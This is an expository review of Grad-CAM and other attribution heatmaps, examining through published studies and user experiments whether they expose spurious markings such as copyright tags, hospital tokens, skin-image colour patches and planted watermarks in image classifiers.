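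A network can also represent the absence of a tag directly, for example with a channel that responds to a plain corner and has a negative weight for "horse". The corner cell then has a negative value, which Grad-CAM's final step sets to zero. One can recover this evidence by displaying negative values in a second colour, or by computing the map for "zebra", where a plain corner may count in favour. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to work on any output with a gradient, so one can also explain the horse score minus the zebra score. All three options require a channel that is active when the tag is absent. Without one, only a comparison with a tagged image shows the difference.

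A marking can also vanish from the map when Grad-CAM adds up the channels. If the object in a cell contributes +3 and a stamp across it contributes −3, the cell's total is zero even before Grad-CAM removes negative totals, and the map is dark there despite strong evidence for and against the class. HiResCAM has the same weakness because it adds up the channels before showing the result.

### Earlier layers and other variants

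Computing Grad-CAM at an earlier layer seems an obvious remedy, since earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives 56 × 56 as a typical size for an early grid, so each cell covers 4 × 4 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A label of 40 × 12 pixels would cover 30 of these cells.

Grad-CAM works poorly at earlier layers because it gives each channel a single weight. A channel in an early layer may respond to vertical edges all over the picture, and the same weight applies to all of them, even if the edges of a letter mattered and those of a fence did not. Rao and colleagues tested this with two-by-two grids of photographs from different classes. They measured how much of a map's positive value fell on the photograph of the class being explained, where chance would be 25%. Across seven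 networks, including VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet designs, Grad-CAM did poorly at every depth except near the final layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation did well at every depth, but only with carefully chosen settings.

Pixel-level maps, by contrast, have fine resolution but a lot of scatter. Rao and colleagues found that blurring greatly improved integrated-gradients maps. On VGG19, with images 448 pixels wide, the blurred maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. But the blurring filter was 257 pixels wide, so it removed the fine resolution needed to locate a small tag.

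Grad-CAM++ is an older variant, designed for images with several instances of a class. It computes each channel's weight from the positive gradients only and counts some positions more than others, but it still assigns one weight per channel. In the lettering example, that weight is positive, so the bottom-right cell is again three times as bright as the stamp. Grad-CAM++ also put more of its map in the unusable strip than Grad-CAM did.

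Recent comparisons give little reason to prefer Grad-CAM++. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues removed or restored pixels in order of brightness and tracked the class score. Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ in both tests, on brain scans and on ordinary photographs. *AgroVisNet* (2026) provides weaker evidence for Grad-CAM. It describes a test on 200 photographs of crop leaves that kept only the areas each map highlighted and measured how far the network's confidence fell. The average drop was 41.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.6% for Grad-CAM++, but this measure favours large highlights. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map highlighting the whole image gets a perfect score. When they compared several measures on artificial images with known correct maps, this one agreed least with those maps.

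LayerCAM is the most direct attempt to make earlier layers usable. Like HiResCAM, it weights every position separately, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. In the lettering example, it gives 4 to the stamp and 0 to the other lettering, which is correct for positive evidence. In Rao and colleagues' test with two photographs of the same class, it did not highlight the disconnected one. On the pituitary tumours, its brightest point fell inside the tumour in 12.3% of scans, compared with 1.3% for Grad-CAM on the same coarse grid.

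However, LayerCAM's maps may get much of this from the image itself. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the parameter randomisation test on the brain-scan network. The table gives the results for the first stage, in which only the final classifier has random weights.

| Method | Lettering example (stamp, other lettering) | Rank correlation of maps after randomising the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.330 |
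| Grad-CAM++ | other lettering three times as bright | 0.683 |
| HiResCAM | 4, 0 | 0.265 |
| LayerCAM | 4, 0 | 0.920 |

Although the network could no longer classify anything, LayerCAM's maps barely changed, probably because LayerCAM drops negative gradients. With random weights, about half of the gradients are still positive, and the sum of half the channels tends to be bright in the same places as before. A LayerCAM map could therefore show a watermark clearly just because the watermark produces strong activations. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran LayerCAM at the last layer, but its designers intended it for earlier layers, where the result may differ.

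Other work combines layers. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, keeps only the strongest spatial patterns in the gradients and averages the resulting maps from a coarse and a fine grid. Adding a 30 × 30 grid to the 8 × 8 one raised the share of pituitary scans with the peak inside the tumour from 7.3% to 27.7%. The improvement depended on giving each position its own weight. When they combined the same two layers using one weight per channel, the share across all tumour types fell from 20.5% to 18.7%. The gain was largest for small targets, which is encouraging for tags, but they tested the method on tumours and everyday objects, not tags. Even the improved map missed most of the smallest tumours.

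Domeniconi and colleagues' method, RefineCAM, multiplies the maps instead of averaging them. It takes a fine map from an early layer and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the maps from all the deeper layers they selected. Only places that are bright in every map stay bright, which removes much of the noise. They tested it with Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and three other methods, but not with plain Grad-CAM. On ResNet-18, it raised Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on a combined quality score with a maximum of 1, and LayerCAM from 0.52 to 0.55. On Swin-Tiny, a transformer, it lowered both methods' scores. Because it multiplies maps, RefineCAM also cannot restore anything the last layer's map has lost. If positive and negative evidence cancel in the cell over a stamp, the product there is zero, however brightly the stamp appears in earlier layers.

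## When does a heatmap catch the marking?

Despite these weaknesses, heatmaps have exposed markings that years of ordinary testing missed. The cases differ in the mapping method, how common the marking was inside and outside the class, and whether anyone altered the marking to see if the prediction changed. The best-known case involved neither Grad-CAM nor a neural network.

### The tag on the horse photographs

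Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was an older design, a Fisher vector classifier, which measures the directions of edges in small patches of a greyscale picture and summarises their distribution. It makes one summary for the whole picture and one for each of seven parts, then gives every number in the summaries a fixed weight for each class. Because each part has its own summary, this classifier can learn to count lettering towards "horse" only when it appears near the bottom left.

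The problem did not show in the test scores. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier reached an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks true horses above other images) of 80.5%, against 81.6% for the network. Over all 20 classes the network led by 72.1% to 60.0%, but the two also tied on sofas, so a close result on one class was not suspicious.

With layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map was brightest on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the dataset and found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse photographs. They describe the tags as distinctive of horse images, so the share outside the class was presumably close to zero. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

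Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The bright area in the corner of its map disappeared, while the rest of the map stayed the same. Removing the tag made virtually no difference to the network's prediction or map. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. These edits show that the tag could determine that classifier's answer in particular photographs, but not how often it did. A later section discusses a challenge to the usual reading of the case.

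The comparison is inexact because the Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 photographs, while the network's further training used the 2012 edition of the benchmark. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to ImageNet, which has related classes such as zebras and sorrel horses, so the network already had good features for recognising horses. But the network had a different fault: it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make each photograph square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye, and found it only by clustering the maps with their method SpRAy.

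Grad-CAM cannot be applied to the Fisher vector classifier, which has no convolutional layers. The horse case is evidence that LRP can expose a tag in the corner of an image, but it does not show whether Grad-CAM would have done so on a network with the same fault.

### Doctors and nurses

To demonstrate Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each profession from an image search engine. Men made up 78% of the doctors and 7% of the nurses. Gender is a spurious feature here, though not a marking like a watermark. A rule that used only gender would be right for (78% + 93%)/2 = 85.5% of such images.

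The network did well on validation images from the same search. It was 82% accurate on a test set with balanced genders in both professions. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. Selvaraju and colleagues then added photographs of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%. In their examples, the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

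The maps pointed to a real problem, but they could easily exaggerate its size. A network that used only gender would score 50% on the balanced test set, so one that scored 82% must also have used a good deal of other information. The follow-up check is indirect because it compares two networks trained on different photographs, and some of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of pictures. Changing the hair or face in a photograph while leaving the coat alone would have been a more direct test.

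Selvaraju and colleagues also had a gender-balanced test set, and counting errors separately for men and women would have revealed the bias without a heatmap. The maps are more useful to a developer who has no such test set and does not yet know which feature to balance.

### Hospital tokens on chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. Sorting the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

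A DenseNet-121 network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored lower when tested within each hospital (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH), where recognising the source doesn't help. Much of the 0.931 therefore probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

The heatmaps in this study came from a different network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital. It was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. They made the heatmaps with class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, on a 7 × 7 grid. Some maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The tokens often differed between hospitals.

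These maps are good evidence that the token helped the network identify the hospital, but they don't show whether the pneumonia network used it, because no map explained a pneumonia score. The token also wasn't necessary for identifying the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated a separate hospital prediction for each cell, and across 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells predicted NIH with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that differences in image processing or compression could reveal the source. Some of those cells may instead have been responding to the token, because a cell's receptive field extends well beyond its own square.

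The token did not stand out in an ordinary map because so many cells favoured the correct hospital. Zech and colleagues made it visible by subtracting the scores for the other two hospitals and then the average over the whole map. This brought out the most influential spots but removed the evidence spread across the image. Someone who saw only the final picture might conclude that covering the token would solve the problem.

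To check whether the pneumonia network relied on which hospital an image came from, Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. The table shows the balanced group and the two extremes.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC on Indiana images |
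|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the same source as its training data and the worse it did on images from elsewhere. This is strong evidence, obtained without a heatmap, that the network relied on signs of the hospital. It does not show how much the network relied on the token, because the token varied together with every other sign of the hospital.

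A second network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its inpatient wards without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so telling the two apart could also help a network predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues looked through the X-rays themselves and found that the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text.

### Colour patches and dark corners on skin images

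The clearest success for Grad-CAM comes from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Many of its photographs show a brightly coloured oval calibration patch on the skin near the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found patches in 46% of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. In this collection, a patch therefore always indicates a benign lesion.

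Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained a VGG-16 network on these images and computed Grad-CAM maps for correctly classified examples. The maps highlighted the patches. They then retrained the network with a penalty on the patches' importance, as measured by a separate attribution method. The patches were dimmer in the new Grad-CAM maps.

The penalty hardly changed performance. On test images without patches, the AUROC was 0.87 for the original network and 0.89 for the one trained with the penalty. On the full test set, the scores were 0.93 and 0.94. A third network, trained without patched images, also scored 0.93 on the full set. These scores can't show whether relying on patches is harmful, because no malignant image in the archive has a patch, so treating patches as a sign of a benign lesion never causes an error there. It could cause one when a malignant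 lesion is photographed next to a patch.

Nauta and colleagues created those missing images. They followed Rieger and colleagues' training procedure closely, so their results apply to nearly the same classifier. They used a second network to replace patches on benign images with realistic skin, and pasted patches onto 361 malignant images, excluding any where the patch would have covered part of the lesion. To check that the artificial skin itself did not disturb the classifier, they also filled in random ovals on images that had never had a patch. The classifier's benign predictions depended partly on the patches, and adding patches to malignant images significantly increased the number it misdiagnosed as benign. Together, the two studies show a marking that is bright on the map and predictions that change when the marking is added or removed, a combination the other Grad-CAM cases lack.

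Later work has found the same reliance in other networks. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes testing ResNet-18 networks by gradually blending patches into ten melanoma images, with five different patches for each image. The patches had the largest effect on networks whose training data had patches on half of the harmless moles. Networks with ImageNet weights also reacted more strongly than those trained on skin images without patches, possibly because colour is useful for recognising everyday objects. A network can therefore react to a bright patch without having learned to connect patches with harmless moles, so an insertion test needs a comparison network.

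Comparing accuracy on patched and unpatched images is easier but less reliable. The unrepaired network in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) classified 87.5% of the patched images correctly and 61.5% of the unpatched ones. Such a gap may not come entirely from reliance on the patch. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) points out that the patched photographs show lesions at a smaller scale and may be easier to classify even for a network that ignores the patch.

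The evidence about dark corners is weaker. Skin images taken through a round lens often have black corners, and in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) found signs that a network was using them. They trained 30 networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles and examined a random selection with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by including and excluding features in many combinations. Two of the networks both had an AUROC of 0.85 but gave opposite answers for one melanoma. The network that got it wrong was 99.6% confident, and its maps highlighted the dark corners.

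Young and colleagues did not compare how often the two kinds of lesion had dark corners, or remove the corners to see whether the model's answer changed. Two different methods highlighted the same place, so the result is less likely to come from Grad-CAM's calculation alone. But most of their maps were hard to interpret. One highlighted almost the entire lesion, so it could not show which part mattered.

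*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports that after the dark corners were removed, network activations moved towards the lesion while accuracy stayed about the same. The shift in activations is to be expected, since the networks could no longer respond to the corners. The stable accuracy could mean that the networks had relied little on the corners, or that they could classify equally well from the lesion alone. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing each prediction before and after removal.

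### Watermarked cats

Researchers in the medical cases had to work with whatever markings the hospitals had left, but Google PAIR controlled the marking and its prevalence in its experiment with cats and dogs. It trained networks on data in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the cats had a watermark in the corner and no dogs did. The maps showed the squared gradient at each pixel, and the experiment did not include Grad-CAM. Google PAIR scored each map by counting how many of the brightest 0.5% of its pixels fell inside a rectangle around the watermark.

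When all the cats were watermarked, most of the brightest pixels fell inside the rectangle. The result was less clear on images without a watermark, and a few maps for unmarked cats missed the corner entirely, even though the network had misclassified those cats as dogs. Two other checks confirmed that the network relied on the watermark. It labelled almost every animal in a set of unmarked images a dog, and covering the bottom left corner of a watermarked cat changed its prediction. A finer grid of covering boxes did not reveal the corner's influence, because each box hid only part of the watermark.

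The maps were less reliable when half of the cats had a watermark. When the network mistook a watermarked dog for a cat, most of the brightest pixels were still in the rectangle. When it mistook an unmarked cat for a dog, very few maps highlighted the corner. Every watermarked animal in the training images is a cat, and if there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, an unmarked animal is a dog with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. A missing watermark is therefore useful evidence for "dog", which helps explain the second mistake, but the network also has to learn what the animals look like.

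A gradient map can sometimes highlight the place where a watermark is missing, which Grad-CAM usually cannot do because the watermark's channel is inactive there. Suppose a watermark of strength m adds 3m to the cat score. On an unmarked image m is 0, but the gradient is still 3 because adding a faint watermark would raise the score. However, if the network's watermark detector responds only above a certain strength, a very faint watermark has no effect and the gradient is zero. This may be why some of Google PAIR's maps missed the corner.

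It is also somewhat unclear what a correct map would look like in this experiment. When half the cats are marked, both the watermark and the animal help predict the label, so the network may well have learned both, and a map that highlights a cat's face may be right. Shuffling the labels and then adding a watermark to every image with one particular label can resolve this. The animal then no longer predicts the label, so a network that beats chance on new images must be using the watermark, and a map that highlights the animal must be wrong.

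### What the successes share

| Spurious feature | Prevalence | Type of map | Follow-up check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag (Lapuschkin and colleagues) | About 20% of horses, distinctive of the class | LRP | Removed from horses, pasted onto a car |
| Gender (Selvaraju and colleagues) | Men were 78% of doctors, 7% of nurses | Grad-CAM | Retraining on more balanced data |
| Hospital token (Zech and colleagues) | Differed between hospitals | Class activation mapping | Varied pneumonia rates, token unchanged |
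| Colour patch (Rieger and colleagues) | About half of benign images, no malignant ones | Grad-CAM | Removed and inserted by Nauta and colleagues |
| Dark corners (Young and colleagues) | Not reported | Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP | None |
| Watermark (Google PAIR) | 50% or 100% of cats, no dogs | Squared gradient | Unmarked images, covering the corner |

The colour patches are the only case with both a Grad-CAM map and a test that removed and inserted the marking. But they were already a known feature of the archive, and Google PAIR had planted its own watermarks. The horse tag is the best example of a heatmap leading researchers to a marking that nobody had noticed.

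In nearly all of these cases, the feature was easy to see and covered a small area away from the object. Even a coarse map can reveal a tag in a corner, because little else would explain a blurred spot there. Gender is a partial exception because the face is part of the person pictured, but it is well separated from the coat and stethoscope. The methods did worse when the evidence was spread out or looked natural. Features that identified the hospital covered most of the X-ray, but the final maps mainly showed the token. The blue padding around aeroplanes looked like more sky, and the maps for Google PAIR's colour-based classifier looked sound.

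The image also has to contain the marking. Any cat image will do if all the cats have a watermark, but four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. On many of those, the Fisher vector classifier responded to hurdles and other background features of riding events. Someone who saw only those maps might have found that fault and stopped looking before finding the tag. For Grad-CAM, a marked image is close to a strict requirement.

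Finally, the map must be computed for the class whose score the marking raises. A skin classifier might label a melanoma benign because there is a colour patch beside it. A doctor might then ask for the "malignant" map to see why the network missed the cancer. If the patch counts against "malignant", Grad-CAM leaves it out of that map, but the "benign" map of the same photograph can show it clearly. Likewise, the tag pasted on the sports car is evidence for "horse", so a map for "car" is the wrong place to look for it. When the cause of an error is unknown, it is worth computing maps for both the correct class and the predicted one.

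## Can people find a marking they do not already suspect?

The researchers in the colour-patch and watermark experiments knew what to look for, but a developer checking an unfamiliar model does not. Some reviewers still recommend Grad-CAM for such checks. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* discusses networks that judge from a photograph how hard it will be to manage a patient's airway. It argues that Grad-CAM will reveal whether such a network relies on background texture or compression artefacts before it is used on patients. This works only if the person looking at the map recognises the fault without a hint.

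Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a marking they don't already suspect. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network that diagnoses knee arthritis from a hospital tag, and who knows nothing about the tag. They concluded that explanations can confirm that a network relies on a visible marking the user already suspects, but don't reliably reveal an unsuspected one. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, so their results don't directly cover Grad-CAM.

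### Networks with a planted fault

Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a marking in one class of each collection. The marking was a text tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. On the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on all the pre-puberty images and no others.

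To confirm that a network relied on the marking, they used a form of insertion test to calculate a "spurious score". They took unmarked images that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the marking, and measured the share that switched to that class. If 150 X-rays qualify and 135 of them switch, the score is 0.9. They counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three markings. These thresholds leave out networks that rely partly on a marking, as might happen when only a fifth of a class carries a tag.

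### Similarity scores for the tag

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They used four measures:

- **Known marking:** the faulty network's map of a marked image, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the marking. A high score is good.
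- **Unknown marking:** the faulty and sound networks' maps of the same unmarked image. A high score is bad, because the faulty network's map then looks normal.
- **False alarm:** the sound and faulty networks' maps of the same marked image. A high score is bad, because the sound network then looks faulty.
- **False alarm against the ideal map:** the sound network's map of a marked image, compared with the ideal map. A high score is again bad.

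The table gives the average scores for the tag.

| Images | Method | Known marking | Unknown marking | False alarm | False alarm against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
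| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues take the unknown-marking scores as evidence that the maps would not alert a user, but by their definition only high scores support that conclusion. Guided backpropagation scores fairly high, from 0.64 to 0.75. Its maps of unmarked images changed little when the network relied on the tag, which fits its failure in the randomisation tests. The other three methods score from 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity or just above it, so their maps looked different for the faulty network.

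That difference may have had nothing to do with the tag, because two sound networks with different random starting weights also produce somewhat different maps. A similarity of 0.37 between a sound and a faulty network would be a clear warning if two sound networks typically scored 0.8, but it would mean almost nothing if they typically scored 0.4. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, but their main tables don't compare the sound networks with one another.

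Even a real difference would hardly help the engineer in the example, who has one network and no fault-free copy to compare it with. An oddity in a single map, such as a bright spot in an empty corner, could still raise suspicion. The similarity scores don't measure how often such oddities occur, so we can't conclude from them whether users would miss the fault.

The false-alarm scores have a different problem, which is that mostly dark maps may account for some of the apparent false alarms. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the sound network's maps resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than the faulty network's maps did (0.71). For SmoothGrad on the knee X-rays, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.49. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods highlight the tag even when the network ignores it. That may be true, but SSIM can also give high scores to dark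 maps. In its standard form, it compares two pictures in small windows and gives a perfect score wherever both are black. The ideal map is black everywhere except on the tag, so a completely black map would score close to 1.

The blur results are easier to interpret. Even on blurred images from the class in question, the known-marking scores were between 0.13 and 0.35 for all methods and datasets. A user who already suspected the blur would get little help from these maps.

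### An audit that includes Grad-CAM

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, measured how much attribution maps, including Grad-CAM, vary between normal networks. They trained 12 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. They also trained four faulty networks on data in which 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the images had their class number printed at the bottom right. Each class had a unique number, so the number alone identified the class.

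For each image, they divided the average distance between the suspect network's map and the 12 sound networks' maps by the average distance among the sound networks' maps. A result well above 1 means the suspect network's map is unusual. Their distance measure, LPIPS, uses the features of another neural network and agrees fairly well with human judgments of similarity. They averaged the results over 50 ordinary ImageNet images and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every sound network. Since those images had no printed numbers, the test resembles the situation of someone who doesn't know about the marking.

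They also tested whether the maps became more unusual when the number was present. Using 40 marked and 40 unmarked images, they calculated the probability that a random marked image had a more unusual map than a random unmarked one. With this many images, any result between 40% and 60% is indistinguishable from chance.

| Method | Faulty networks detected | 10% marked in training | 30% marked | 50% marked | 100% marked |
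|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4 of 4 | 82% | 77% | 85% | 42% |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 of 4 | 72% | 77% | 80% | 69% |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 53% | 55% | 53% | 53% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 51% | 70% | 64% | 57% |

Grad-CAM did poorly on both tests. A thirteenth sound network would look more unusual than the other 12 about once in 13 tries by chance, so one detection in four is weak evidence that Grad-CAM responded to the fault at all. Two other versions of the distance measure gave the same detection rate. Caricatures, a method that draws pictures of what a network's inner layers respond to, also detected only one of the four.

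The integrated-gradients result complicates Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion. On images without the marking, the integrated-gradients maps of all four faulty networks differed from normal by more than sound networks usually differ from one another. A developer with a dozen sound networks to compare against could have noticed that something was wrong. Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge that developers often have no such reference set. Their test is also easy by design, because real networks differ in much more than their random seeds.

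Grad-CAM scored much higher, 95% to 99%, at recognising images with a backdoor trigger, a small pattern that an attacker has trained the network to respond to. One possible reason is that a trigger changes the predicted class, so the map is for a different class than the sound networks' maps. A printed number that matches the object leaves the prediction unchanged, so a marking that agrees with the true class may be harder to notice than one that causes an error.

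### Can Grad-CAM highlight an empty corner?

Birchfield's (2026) teaching demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives a more favourable result for Grad-CAM on unmarked images. A small network learned to tell cats from cars using 300 training images of each. Every car image had a white 5 × 5 pixel square in its top left corner, and no cat image did. The network was 98.0% accurate on marked test images and 63.0% on clean ones.

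On marked images, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the square every time. On clean images, it was still in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. For a second network, trained without the square, the brightest point was never there on marked images. Someone who saw many maps with a bright spot in an empty corner might well become suspicious, even without knowing about the square.

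Grad-CAM normally can't show a missing marking, but this network may have learned a channel that responds to an empty corner, because every training image with an empty corner was a cat. Alternatively, the maps may have been blank. If all the evidence in an image counts against the class, Grad-CAM's last step sets the whole map to zero, and common software then reports the first cell, in the top left corner, as the maximum. Birchfield doesn't say how the demonstration treated blank maps. Repeating the demonstration with the square in another corner would distinguish the two explanations.

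### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, which estimates how strongly a class depends on a feature named in advance. Participants in the control condition saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

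| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group that was unaware of the possible fault rejected the faulty model. Among the groups that were warned, only the one that saw concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. A warning alone was not enough, since those who saw only predictions still gave the model a 4.

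The heatmaps did have some effect. Uninformed participants gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with predictions alone, a statistically significant difference. They gave the sound model a 4 with SmoothGrad, so the lower rating doesn't seem to reflect a general distrust of heatmaps. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer with no firm opinion is unlikely to stop a deployment.

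The advantage of concept scores is also smaller than it first appears. Informed participants who saw concept scores rated the sound model 3 and the faulty model 2, while those who saw SmoothGrad rated the models 4 and 3, so the gap was one point in both cases. Concept scores may have led to a rejection partly because they made people more sceptical of both models.

Concept scores also require someone to think of the marking first. On the hand X-rays, the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not differ detectably between sound and faulty networks. Only testing directly for the tag or the stripes revealed the problem, and a direct test for the blur missed it. Adebayo and colleagues also considered ACE, which cuts images into segments and proposes concepts automatically. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and didn't work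 for the stripes or the blur.

Ranking training images has a similar limitation, because the user must start from an image with the marking. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that highlights the parts of training images that influenced a prediction. In one test, some of the dogs in the training set had a coloured patch, and the method had to trace mistakes on images of ships with the same patch back to it. Someone could prepare those ship images only if they already knew about the patch.

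### Seeing the fault and rejecting the model

People may notice that a map looks wrong and still not reject the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in a training set in front of the same sky and every dog in front of the same bamboo forest. The trained network correctly classified 97% of the backgrounds when they were shown without an animal, so it had learned to use them.

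The study compared maps from 15 attribution methods, not including Grad-CAM, with two ideal maps. The first ideal map highlighted the whole background. Thirteen methods had similarity scores between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second ideal map gave more weight to the parts of the background that the method being tested highlighted when the animal was absent. Scores against this map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, but the test was easier because the ideal map was partly based on the method's own output.

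In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images of dogs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated on the same five-point scale how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Heatmap | Median for sound model | Median for model that used the background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
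| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

For each kind of heatmap, most participants said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected. With two of the methods, the median rating was on the negative side of the scale, but ratings varied widely and some people still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues reasonably describe the participants as uncertain, though these heatmaps evidently helped more than those in the 2022 study. A background is also larger and easier to see than a tag.

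Participants were much more decisive about models with other faults, such as one trained on wrong labels, and mostly based those decisions on incorrect predictions. If the test images also carry a class-wide marking, the viewer loses that clue and has only the map to judge by.

### People using Grad-CAM

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that Grad-CAM can help people understand a biased classifier. The study used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. This experiment had 242 participants, each of whom used only one kind of heatmap. In each of three sessions, they studied five images with the network's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its answers on seven new images without heatmaps.

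| Heatmap | Correct after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

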